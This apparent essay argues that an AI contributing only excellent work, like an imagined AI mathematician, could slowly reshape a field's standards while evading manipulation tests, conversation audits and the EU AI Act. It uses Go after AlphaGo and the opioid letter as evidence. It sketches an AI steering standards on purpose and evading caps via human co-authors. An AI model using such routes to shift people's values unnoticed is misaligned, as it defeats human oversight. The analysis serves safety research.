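# Why slow, diffuse and practitioner-endorsed shifts in standards evade influence detection

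## The claim and the ideas behind it

Mathematics, Go, judging and many other shared activities have their own standards of good work. These standards change over the years as people learn from teachers, imitate work they admire and award one another prizes and posts. AI systems now contribute work to some of these activities. AI safety researchers would like to know when an AI system is changing what people believe or value, and methods for finding this out are called influence detection. These methods can look for a suspicious act, a sudden shift, a traceable source or a complaint. The claim is that an AI could change a whole community's standards without producing any of these signs.

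Suppose an AI mathematician acts on the world only by publishing good proofs. It doesn't lobby journals or write to hiring committees, and it never lies. Its proofs are all correct, and most are short and written in a formal language that a computer can check line by line, but few explain why their theorems are true. At first the AI publishes a handful of papers a year. After twenty years, its proofs fill much of the canon, the body of work that newcomers study and mathematicians treat as exemplary. The AI has become a dominant producer, a participant that supplies a large share of that canon. Referees now ask for the checkable file before they read the argument. Students write in the same terse style, and most people see a long explanatory proof as padding. If asked, mathematicians would sincerely say that standards have risen.

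Perhaps they have. Certainty has value, and the old explanatory papers contained mistakes. But *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that good proofs also "reveal connections" and sometimes introduce the concepts that lead to the next discovery. This community has stopped valuing those benefits.

The case is imaginary, but mathematicians, who spent much of 2026 arguing about AI's effect on their field, expect parts of it. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, predicts that automation will change which forms of proof people value and that formal checking will change what journals expect. Some participants wanted formal proof to play a greater role in research and teaching, while others argued for the opposite. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) foresees a possible move toward "verified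 but partially opaque results". There is also a technical reason for an AI to lean this way. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), the parts of mathematical work beyond deductive proof are harder to verify automatically, and so harder to teach by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by earning rewards for good outputs.

Standards could also drift the other way. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) suggests that work machines do easily will lose its value, at least with hiring committees, and mathematicians might then come to prize the explanation that the machines leave out. The AI's output would still have set off the change, so the argument doesn't depend on the direction of the drift.

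*Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* recounts an earlier thought experiment of this kind by the Fields Medalist Akshay Venkatesh. He imagined a program called "Alephzero" that teaches itself school and college mathematics, and explored what its arrival might mean for research. In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, Venkatesh (2025) wrote that mechanical reasoning will change what mathematics is as well as how people do it, and that practitioners and society must renegotiate the matter. They can do this only if they notice the change.

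### Practices and their standards

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the word "practice" its technical meaning in *After Virtue* (1981), and Bernacchio and Sinnicks (2025) reproduce his definition in *Practice, Reason, and the Good*. In plainer words, a practice is a complex, cooperative human activity with an established place in society. It has standards of excellence, the criteria by which practitioners judge work good or bad. By trying to meet them, people gain goods that only this kind of activity can offer. They also become better able to do excellent work and understand more fully what the activity is for. MacIntyre adds that the standards are "partially definitive" of the activity, so if enough of them change, people are doing something else.

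MacIntyre's own example is a child learning chess. An adult offers candy for playing and more candy for winning, and a child who wants only the candy has every reason to cheat. Later the child may come to enjoy the analysis and strategy for their own sake, and cheating would then defeat the purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* retells the example and notes how loosely he defined a practice. He counted farming as a practice but not planting turnips or playing tic-tac-toe, and mathematics clearly qualifies.

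Newcomers to a practice don't choose its standards. "To enter into a practice is to accept the authority of those standards," MacIntyre writes, in a passage that Kazakov's *Exclusion and Legitimacy* (2021) applies to guitar-making. A beginner at chess can't declare himself a grandmaster. He has to rely on better players to judge him, and he gains a say in the standards only with experience. Meanwhile, the standards shape his wants as well as his skills. Bernacchio and Sinnicks mention an aspiring basketball player who watches videos of Steph Curry and learns that his preferred way of shooting is inadequate. Because he learned much of his taste from the practice, he may have no independent taste by which to judge a change in its standards.

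Standards also change, and MacIntyre's definition of a practice includes this growth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that chess players may have to rethink their game to compete with computers, and the new methods then become part of the tradition. In *Narrative and the Rationality of Mathematical Practice*, Corfield extends the account to mathematics. He quotes MacIntyre's view that standards are justified historically. A new standard deserves acceptance because, and to the extent that, it repairs the defects of the one before. On this view, mathematics would be in poor health if its standards stopped changing. This is a problem for anyone building a detector, because one that flagged every change would constantly raise alarms in a healthy practice.

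Corfield also borrows a distinction from the historian Leo Corry. The "body" of mathematics consists of theorems, proofs, techniques and open problems. The "images" are judgments about that body, such as which problem matters most, which approach deserves the effort and how the subfields fit together. Work within the body cannot settle these judgments. A computer can certify that a proof is correct, but referees also reject correct papers because they find them uninteresting, which is a judgment that belongs to the images. Everything the AI mathematician publishes goes into the body, where anyone can check it, but the change that matters happens in the images.

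### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer brought MacIntyre's idea into AI safety in his 2026 essay *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient. A familiar worry in the field is that a capable enough AI with a goal such as "maximize the amount of good mathematics" would have a reason to seize computers, money and power, because they would help it reach that goal. Grietzer thinks the trouble starts with the form of the goal. People who care about kindness, he argues, try to promote kindness kindly, and artists promote art by making art. His formula is "promote x x-ingly", which for a mathematician means serving the future of mathematics by doing excellent mathematics now.

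This works only if excellent work helps advance the practice. Grietzer draws on the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes the best mathematics as part of a larger story that generates more good mathematics of many kinds. For Grietzer, this means that the most excellent mathematical actions must also be roughly the best at producing future excellence. He allows for exceptions. If a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematical research on condition that the mathematician Jacob Lurie do some long division by hand, that routine calculation would be the most useful mathematics done that day. In ordinary circumstances, he thinks, excellent work is also the work that best produces future excellence.

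He writes that an AI with this outlook "will only care about influencing the future by feeding excellent mathematical work" into the process by which mathematics spreads its own excellence. This looks like a safety property because an AI that cares about no other route has no motive to bribe an editor or take over a data center. Its work is public, and other mathematicians can check it. Its overseers only need to ask whether each thing it does is mathematics, without forecasting the long-run consequences.

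Grietzer doubts that this question always has a clear answer. Is a mathematician doing mathematics when she picks up her pen, takes the bus to the office or buys amphetamines? An AI working on a proof might open a Python console, search the web for papers or harvest the Earth for computing power, and at some point in that series it has stopped doing mathematics. He calls such questions "complex, rather than nonsensical" and judges the prospects for a safe AI mathematician "good, but not simple".

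That doubt is about which borderline actions fall within the permitted channel. Slow influence is a challenge even for actions that clearly do, such as publishing an excellent proof, which everybody agrees is mathematics. Even if philosophers solved the boundary problem completely and the AI did nothing but publish, it could still change what mathematicians regard as excellent.

Grietzer would not call every change in standards a failure. He holds that a practice's ultimate norms are partly defined by the series of norms people arrive at through their best efforts, and he treats attempted excellence as a filter on harmful interference. A shift that comes about through excellent work therefore has some claim to be the practice's own development. But he also quotes Tao's warning that a consensus about how a field should progress can lead to imbalances "if they are not detected and corrected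 in time", so someone has to notice any imbalance that the filter lets through.

### The argument

The case against noticing goes as follows.

1. The permitted channel can itself change the standards. Newcomers learn from excellent work and practitioners measure other work against it, so an AI that publishes nothing else still shapes what people count as excellent. An act-level check, which examines one output at a time, finds a correct proof every time.
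2. A slow change passes trend monitors, which compare measurements over time and raise an alarm when they differ enough.
3. A diffuse change resists attribution. When it runs through thousands of papers, teachers, referees and prize committees, nobody can easily show that the AI caused it, or how much of it.
4. An endorsed change draws no complaint. The people best placed to object sincerely approve, because their taste has moved along with the standards.
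5. So when a change is slow, diffuse and endorsed, the usual checks stay silent, whether or not the change is legitimate, that is, whether or not it came about in an acceptable way.

The conclusion holds only if the shift is slow, diffuse and endorsed by practitioners. If the mathematicians' preferences flipped within a year, a trend monitor would catch it. If one famous paper caused the shift, historians could point to that paper. If journals forced the new style on unwilling authors, the authors would protest.

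The argument takes the idea of a permitted channel from Grietzer and the idea of moving standards from MacIntyre and his readers. Its premises about slowness, diffuseness and approval rest on statistics, the study of causal inference and the philosophy of preference and manipulation. Support for the premises is uneven. The first premise has support from mathematicians who expect automation to change the forms of proof they value. The premises about slowness and diffuseness depend on the limits of the available instruments, and a better instrument could make either false.

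Silence from the checks does not show wrongdoing. Even if no check would catch a bad change, it doesn't follow from the five steps that one is probably under way. Suppose an observer starts with odds of nine to one that a change is legitimate, and the checks would stay silent in 95% of legitimate cases and 90% of illegitimate ones. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by 95/90 when the checks stay silent, which gives 9.5 to one, so she becomes very slightly more confident that the change is legitimate. If the two percentages were equal, her odds would not change, and she would have to look for some other kind of evidence.

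### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who are angry about a change in standards tend to answer three separate questions at once: whether the standards changed, who changed them, and whether the change came about legitimately. Corfield quotes the mathematician Vladimir Arnold, who complained that "a strong mafia of left-brained mathematicians" drove geometry out of mathematical education in the middle of the twentieth century, first in France and later in most other countries. Arnold describes the change, blames a group for it and condemns them. A reader could accept that geometry had left the classroom and still doubt that any mafia removed it, or that anybody behaved badly.

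The electric guitar shows how far apart the answers can be. The standard for good guitar tone clearly changed. In the 1950s, as Kazakov tells it, jazz, blues and rock 'n' roll players generally wanted a clean tone. Then in 1965 the Rolling Stones had a huge hit with "(I Can't Get No) Satisfaction", whose main riff Keith Richards played through a distortion pedal. Demand for the pedals rose sharply, and genres later developed their own standards for good distortion.

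The cause is much less clear. A Howlin' Wolf record had featured a distorted guitar in 1951. The makers of Richards's pedal designed it to copy a mixing desk fault that musicians had found by accident while recording a song in 1960. Richards meant his riff only as a placeholder for a horn part, and he panicked when he heard it on the radio. Credit for the new standard could go to him, to the manager who released the track, to the pedal's makers or to the guitarists who followed. Hardly anyone would call the change illegitimate, whoever gets the credit.

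Banking is a less cheerful comparison. Bernacchio and Sinnicks cite Robson's account, in which "old banking" was once a practice with its own virtues but gradually lost its focus on them under institutional targets and market competition. Critics of this change can point to the outside pressure that caused it. That doesn't settle the dispute, because, as Bernacchio and Sinnicks point out, an outsider might reply that greater efficiency and economic growth were worth the loss.

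The AI mathematician gains influence as the guitarists did, through work that people admire, so the bankers' complaint about outside pressure is hard to make. To show that standards have changed, an investigator needs a baseline, meaning a state or course of events to compare them with, such as how often prize committees used to honor explanatory proofs. To show that the AI caused the change, she needs to know what mathematicians would have come to prize without it, and no record of that exists. Whether the influence was legitimate is a separate question. It was persuasion if the proofs gave mathematicians reasons they could assess for preferring the new style, and closer to manipulation if the proofs worked by bypassing their judgment. She could not determine which it was even by measuring exactly how far the standards had moved.

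## How education, imitation and reputation move a community's standards

The AI mathematician in the thought experiment only publishes. It has no students and sits on no committees, so its influence has to spread through other people. They can teach from its work, imitate colleagues who write in its style, and award the prizes and posts that determine who teaches next.

### The three channels

Education reaches people before they can judge what they are learning. A student who reads fifty terse proofs in her first year will probably write a terse one herself, without being told that terseness is a virtue. In Go, teaching material follows expert practice closely. Players often begin with joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that leave both sides about equally well placed. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that professionals use the good sequences both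 to teach learners and to play in important matches, so when professionals replace a sequence, the next class learns the replacement. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) notes that learners now often hear that the usual reply has a better alternative, which AI suggested first.

People keep imitating others after their lessons end. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001) that humans evolved to seek out highly skilled people and defer to them in return for the chance to learn. A learner usually can't tell which of an expert's habits lead to success, so she copies many of them. She may also not know who the experts are, so she watches whom other people defer to. Researchers call this prestige bias. Conformist bias is the tendency to copy whatever most people do.

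Both reputation and popularity influence Go players. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticized a particular eighth move in one opening. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate, but Beheim recounts that it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. He also cites evidence that players choose moves partly because they are popular, even after accounting for how well the moves perform. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, point out that conformist bias responds to how common a view appears to be, so repeated exposure can make a minority view look like the majority's. An AI that publishes hundreds of papers in one style could make that style seem the most common to mathematicians while most of them still write in another.

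Prizes, citations and hiring then determine whose work counts as exemplary and who gets students. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who use AI become research leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who don't. AI may not have caused this, since ambitious scientists may pick up new tools sooner, but either way scientists who use AI get to train the next generation a little earlier. The same research links AI adoption to a 4.63% fall in the volume of topics that scientists study and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another.

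Each channel reinforces the others, and together they can change mathematics without anyone wanting it to change. Suppose a department hires a young mathematician because of her long list of machine-checked proofs. She chooses the reading for her graduate course and includes the papers she learned from, many of them by the AI. Her students notice that such work gets people hired. A few years later, they referee papers and ask authors for the checkable file. The authors comply, such papers become common in journals, and the next hiring committee considers them normal.

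Reputation can also slow a change in standards. Professors keep their posts for decades, and a hiring committee that values explanation can go on choosing people who explain well. This preserves the standard only if the committee's successors value explanation too.

### An illustrative model of the drift

A small model gives a feel for the speed. It is purely illustrative, with invented numbers.

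Let x be the community's average standard, on a scale from 0, where mathematicians prize explanation, to 1, where they prize checkability. Each year newcomers replace a fraction r of practitioners, and they take their standard from the canon. The AI supplies a share s of the canon, and its work leans toward a point a on the same scale. The rest of the canon leans whichever way the community currently does. A newcomer's standard is therefore s·a + (1 − s)·x(t). Everyone else keeps the standard they had, so the new average is

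x(t+1) = x(t) + r·s·(a − x(t)).

Each year the community closes a fraction r·s of the gap between its standard, x, and the AI's, a. Suppose x starts at 0.2, meaning that people mostly prize explanation, and a is 1. Suppose also that r is 0.04, which corresponds to careers of about 25 years, and that the AI supplies half the canon, so s is 0.5. In the first year x rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.016. It reaches about 0.35 after ten years, and closing half the gap takes about 34 years.

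| AI's share of the canon (s) | Shift in the first year | x after ten years | Years to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003 | 0.23 | 173 |
| 50% | 0.016 | 0.35 | 34 |
| 90% | 0.029 | 0.45 | 19 |

A successful producer's share, s, would probably grow. If s starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points a year, the first-year shift is 0.0016. By the twentieth year, when the AI supplies the whole canon, the yearly shift is about 0.022 and x has reached 0.48. The drift can also make s grow faster, because a community that now values checkable work more will let more of the AI's papers into its canon.

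In the model, the human part of the canon moves along with the community. If it instead stays at 0.2, because students keep reading the old masters, the first-year shift is exactly the same, and x after ten years is 0.33 instead of 0.35. But x can then never pass 0.6, while in the original version it keeps moving toward 1. Ten years of data would hardly distinguish the two cases.

The AI in the model has another advantage: it never learns from anyone, so its standard stays fixed while everyone else's moves. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review mathematical models and experiments in which a small fraction of agents with fixed behavior substantially changes how a population behaves, for instance by stabilizing cooperation. Real AI systems do learn from human work, so their lean comes partly from that work. Guilbeault, Srinivasa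 Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, distinguish AI as a mirror of culture from AI as an engine of it, and think the same systems act as both. In the model, a perfect mirror would have *a* equal to *x*, and nothing would move. An AI that learned its habits from a proof checker's rewards, however, could have a lean that no human community ever had.

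### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go is the best place to check whether experts take up standards from machines, because professionals have recorded their games for centuries and superhuman play arrived on a known date. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. In February 2017 Leela, a strong AI program, became available to the public, and professionals began to study with such engines.

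*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the study used KataGo, a superhuman engine, to compare the player's chance of winning with the chance after the engine's preferred move. The quality of play changed little for the first 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began departing from known sequences earlier in their games.

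Memorizing the engine's moves can't fully explain why professionals improved. About 60% of the human moves differed from the engine's choice, and Shin and colleagues found that these moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players seem to have learned something more general about how to judge a position. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise found that observing an AI's reasoning process seems to improve human decisions.

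There is some evidence that the engines caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while peers with access did. It also estimates that the quality of individual decisions rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a related analysis of 749,190 moves, found that young players improved most.

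Changes in Go players' style come closer to a new standard than improvements in their play do, since players have always wanted to win. Choi and colleagues looked at the first eight moves that players exchange in a corner, using professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before the engines arrived, the four most common sequences made up a steady 8–13% of the total. Their share then jumped to 37%. The sequence that became the most popular had hardly ever appeared before, and it soon reached 18.7%.

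This happened much faster than the drift model allows. With turnover of 4% a year, newcomers would make up only about 15% of the profession after four years, so veterans must have changed their habits too. When experts retrain themselves, a community's standards can change before those experts retire. Amateur chess players may change in a similar way. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) grouped chess players by how much AI feedback they had received and found that groups with more feedback used less varied openings, with a correlation of −0.59.

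In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured a different aspect of style, which they call strategic tension. They treated the groups of stones and the contested areas on a board as a network. Two of these are strongly linked if placing an extra stone somewhere tends to change the outlook for both. They measured tension as the network's largest eigenvalue, which is high when one move can affect many parts of the board at once. A player who settles each fight before starting another keeps the tension low.

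In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension stayed roughly level until 2007, climbed after 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019. It then settled well above its old level and just below that of a superhuman engine. General improvement can't explain this, because stronger players normally have lower tension than weaker ones. Tension also has little to do with who is winning. Professionals seem to have moved toward the way engines play, leaving more of the board unresolved for longer, but they still handle the tension less well than engines do. In close games since 2016, professionals made errors that lost at least three points on 4.4% of moves, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of tournament programs.

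Cerioli and colleagues connect the rise after 2008 with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them. Something else probably started the change, and AlphaGo's successors pushed it further.

AI's effect looks smaller still over a longer period. Beheim studied the first two moves of 118,348 Go games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level and no new family of openings appeared. Variety had been declining since the mid-1980s and reached its low point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Professionals in the early 1930s changed openings far more than AlphaGo did.

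This is compatible with the jump in corner sequences, because a dominant producer shifts a standard only where its lean differs from the community's. Engines trained through self-play arrived at much the same first moves as humans had, so players had little to change there. In the model's terms, a − x was close to zero for the opening moves and large for the corner sequences that follow.

None of these measures captures what players admire, and the evidence for that is mostly testimony. Lee Sedol retired three years after his defeat. "I learned Go as an art," he says in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), and he doesn't consider copying moves "from an answer key" to be art. He says Go has become a "mind sport". One retired champion can't speak for a profession, but his departure illustrates an effect that the model leaves out. The average standard moves faster if the people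 who hold the old one most firmly leave early.

Go also differs from mathematics in that players can test a style by whether it wins more games. They therefore had good reason to adopt a style that won more. No such test shows whether a proof is illuminating, so mathematicians would have less evidence for either adopting or resisting an AI's style.

### Whether people will imitate a machine

One might object that prestige bias is suited to copying people. A human expert's habits are likely to work for her student because the two have roughly the same goals and abilities, but an AI's habits may not. A graduate student can't use a way of doing mathematics that depends on reading ten thousand papers in an afternoon. And if machines do all the admired work, young people may lose the human models they would have imitated. Lee says that he used to inspire fans by advancing the techniques of Go,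 and that his reason for playing is gone. On this view, a large amount of AI work would weaken imitation altogether, and standards would stop drifting.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a study in which people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each side is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared once people learned that their partner was a bot. Youngblood and colleagues report a different experiment in which merely believing that a partner was an AI made people conform more. These results seem compatible, because people may feel that they owe a machine nothing and still trust its answers, and trust matters more than obligation for learning.

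Prestige also matters less where people can see success for themselves. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) distinguishes copying visibly competent people from copying people whom others admire, which is a shortcut for when competence is hard to see. Go players didn't need to admire AlphaGo to copy it, because they could watch it win. In mathematics, a proof checker can show that a proof is correct, but people still have to judge its depth and interest, so the objection is stronger there.

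Lower prestige would slow the drift rather than stop it. If newcomers give the AI's papers half the weight they give to papers by humans, an AI that supplies half the canon has an effective share of one third, and the time needed to close half the gap rises from 34 years to about 52.

More importantly, the objection overlooks the people who spread the engine's patterns. A young player who could never admire an engine may well admire the world's best professionals, who adopted engine-era patterns the most. In Choi and colleagues' data, the ten most common corner sequences of 2021 made up 66.8% of the corner sequences used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth.

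In an experiment that Youngblood and colleagues describe, researchers placed three AI agents in the first generation of a chain of learners. The agents had found a counterintuitive strategy that only one person in 600 discovered alone. The strategy spread and then survived through four more generations, in which people had only other people to copy. Similarly, a mathematician could learn a taste that originated with a machine from a teacher she admires, even if she has never had a high opinion of machines.

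### The letter on opioid addiction

A similar shift happened in medicine without any AI. In January 1980 the New England Journal of Medicine printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had checked the records of 11,882 hospital patients who received at least one narcotic, and found only four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. Their records didn't cover people who take opioids at home for months.

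*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, published in the same journal by Pamela Leung and colleagues in 2017, reported 608 citations of the letter. Of these, 439 (72%) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% did not mention that the patients it described had been in hospital. Other letters published in the journal around the same time had a median of 11 citations.

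Citations to the letter increased after the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in the mid-1990s. Its maker, Purdue Pharma, trained sales staff to tell doctors that the risk of addiction was less than one percent, as Art Van Zee recounted in *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (2009). The company also funded more than 20,000 educational programs about pain. Doctors thus encountered the same reassuring claim in journals, in courses and from respected colleagues, and a doctor who withheld opioids for fear of addiction could now seem out of date.

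The count shows how researchers turned a narrow finding into a general rule by repeating it. It doesn't show how many prescriptions the letter caused, because Purdue's marketing and a wider campaign to treat pain more seriously also encouraged prescribing, and doctors might have changed their minds without Porter and Jick. The letter was accurate, just as the AI mathematician's proofs are correct, but people took it to establish more than it did.

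### When a whole culture drifts

Some AI safety researchers fear the same process on a much larger scale. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture bit by bit as AI takes over the work that once required them, even if no AI tries to seize power. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers the loss of influence over culture the most dangerous of the three and calls it "self-concealing". People notice when they lose their jobs or when their votes stop mattering, but culture shapes what people want, so they may find nothing wrong with a culture that has drifted away from their interests.

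Sahoo describes AI displacing people in three roles: producing culture, selecting what spreads, and being the partners with whom others talk and work out their values. The AI mathematician fills only the first role. If AI systems also refereed the papers and tutored the students, they would act directly in all three, and human committees would no longer slow changes in standards.

His case rests on argument rather than measurement, and his main example doesn't fit it very well. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney, which other companies' models could later reproduce. Far from concealing itself, Sydney was in the newspapers within weeks. Go players noticed what was happening to them too, and some wrote books with titles like *How to Play Go the AI Way!*

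So a drift in standards probably also has to be slow to go unnoticed. Go changed so quickly that the same professionals played in both styles and could compare them. In the drift model, by the time the community has closed half the gap, about three quarters of the original mathematicians have left. The newcomers who replaced them know the original standard only from books and older colleagues.

### Aimed and by-product influence

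A producer may intend to shift standards or may shift them as a by-product of something else. Porter and Jick wrote a short letter reporting what they had found in some hospital records. Purdue, which wanted doctors to prescribe more opioids, used the same letter to promote them. A doctor who read a citation to the letter couldn't have told from the citation alone whether the influence on her was intended or a by-product.

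Like Porter and Jick, Go engines were not trying to change a community's standards, even if players now care less about elegance. Their only objective is to win, and Beheim remarks that their advice ignores human preferences about elegance and excitement. The AI mathematician's terseness could be just as innocent, if its developer rewarded correct proofs and never thought about style. A different AI might publish terse proofs to make referees prize them, perhaps so that its own papers will do better in future. If the two AIs had the same share and the same lean, they would move x along exactly the same path.

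An AI that aims to change a community's standards would behave differently from one that doesn't if circumstances changed. The AI without that aim would write the same proofs even if nobody read them, whereas the other would choose its problems, style and timing to suit its readers and would adjust when they resisted.

Grietzer's imagined AI is harder to classify. It cares about influencing the future of mathematics, but only by contributing excellent work. It aims for mathematics to keep flourishing, which need not involve aiming for any particular standard of proof.

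A shift can also sustain itself without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains each new version of the AI on mathematicians' ratings. Earlier versions have already increased the preference for terse proofs among the raters, who now reward terseness a little more. The next version then favors terse proofs more strongly, which moves the community's standard further in the same direction.

The difference matters most to anyone trying to stop the drift. If journals limited the number of papers they accepted from the AI, a producer without an aim would have less influence. A producer that wanted its style to prevail would have a reason to spread it another way, for example by supplying proofs to human authors who publish them under their own names.

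## Why checks on single acts find nothing to flag

In the drift model's first ten years, an AI mathematician that supplies half the canon moves the community's average standard from 0.2 to about 0.35. An overseer trying to catch this would probably start by examining the papers one at a time, which is how most existing methods for catching harmful influence work.

These methods look for falsehood, pressure, flattery, hidden aims and exploited weaknesses. A dishonest used-car salesman might use all five. He might lie about the mileage, invent another buyer who is coming at noon, and praise the customer's eye for a bargain while keeping quiet about his bonus for selling that model. He may have picked her because the paperwork confuses her. An investigator with a recording of the sale and a copy of his pay slip could find all of this.

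### Testing a model for manipulation

AI developers now test their models for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes the method Google DeepMind used on Gemini 3 Pro. The paper distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by whether the influence deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason.

The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person gave an opinion, from 0 to 100, about a public policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of nutritional supplements. Some then read cards that favored one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model, which followed hidden instructions to argue for one side. Afterwards everyone gave an opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

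To measure how often the model tried to manipulate people, the researchers had a second language model check one response at a time for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. To measure whether the attempts succeeded, they compared people's opinions and choices after a single conversation with those of people who had read the cards.

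When the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its responses about public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. The extra manipulation often made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

A published proof would pass the check for cues because it contains no threats, promises or appeals to guilt. A good proof should make readers more confident that the theorem is true, but their confidence would come from checking the argument, which is rational persuasion. The researchers could also ask readers, before and after reading the proof, how much they value short checkable proofs over long explanatory ones. One proof would hardly change the answers, and random variation would hide any difference.

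Akbulut and colleagues studied one person talking to one model, so they say their method "only partially addresses" the manipulation of groups or whole societies. They also note that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

### Studying real conversations

Experiments can miss what happens when people use AI in their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Because of privacy restrictions, they examined each conversation separately and couldn't follow a person from one to the next.

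A language model rated the danger in each conversation from none to severe. The most common kind of severe case, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases a day.

A mathematician's request for help with a lemma would probably not appear in these ratings, because the researchers first screened out purely technical conversations. They had good reason to, since fewer than 1% of all conversations about software development showed moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. The ratings also leave out proofs published in journals, because they cover only conversations.

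Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user returning to say that a message the AI had written for her didn't sound like her. They found signs of distorted beliefs and actions but none of distorted value judgments, though they point out that this doesn't rule them out. People regret a message when it conflicts with values they still hold. Someone whose values have changed may have nothing to regret, so this method is weakest at detecting the kind of change that would matter in mathematics.

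### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union has banned some AI manipulation outright, in Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the article using the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025. A practice is illegal only if all of the following hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
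- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques are meant to distort the behavior of a person or group materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behavior causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

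The Commission also expects a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behavior and the harm.

The law is broader than the two research methods because a "practice" can include many acts. A regulator could in principle treat twenty years of publishing as one practice, but would still have to identify a forbidden technique. The AI mathematician's proofs are correct, and it signs them openly. The Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, and transparent, accurate influence generally counts as lawful. Since the ban applies only when every condition is met, the regulator's case would fail for lack of a forbidden technique.

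Other parts of the law fit slow influence fairly well. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to distort anything. The Commission's account of subliminal techniques covers effects on how people form values and opinions, and cumulative effects can help make a harm significant. But these provisions matter only once a regulator has found a forbidden technique. The regulator would also have to show financial, physical or psychological harm, and it's hard to see which of these a community suffers when it stops valuing explanation.

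In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticized a draft of the law for protecting people's behavior but not their preferences. They feared that if an AI changed people's preferences and this affected their behavior only much later, the delay would put the influence out of the law's reach. Their amendment would bring the law closer to covering what happens to the mathematicians, but it would ban only systems that "purposefully and materially" distort preferences, which an AI that simply publishes good proofs does not do.

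Nobody knows yet how strictly authorities will interpret these conditions. The ban became enforceable in August 2025, and by early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action under any of the Act's prohibitions.

These checks can all work as designed without flagging the AI mathematician, because each detects a particular kind of wrongdoing and a correct, signed and useful proof involves none of them.

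### How harmless acts add up

Derek Parfit described the underlying problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn increases the pain by too little for the victim to notice. By the end of the day the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their routine so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

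Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong, because it may belong to a set of acts that together harm people. Small benefits add up in the same way. If a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men, each man gets a full drink, although he couldn't notice if any one pint were missing. Sharma and colleagues have a similar worry about AI conversations, where instances that seem innocuous one at a time can compound.

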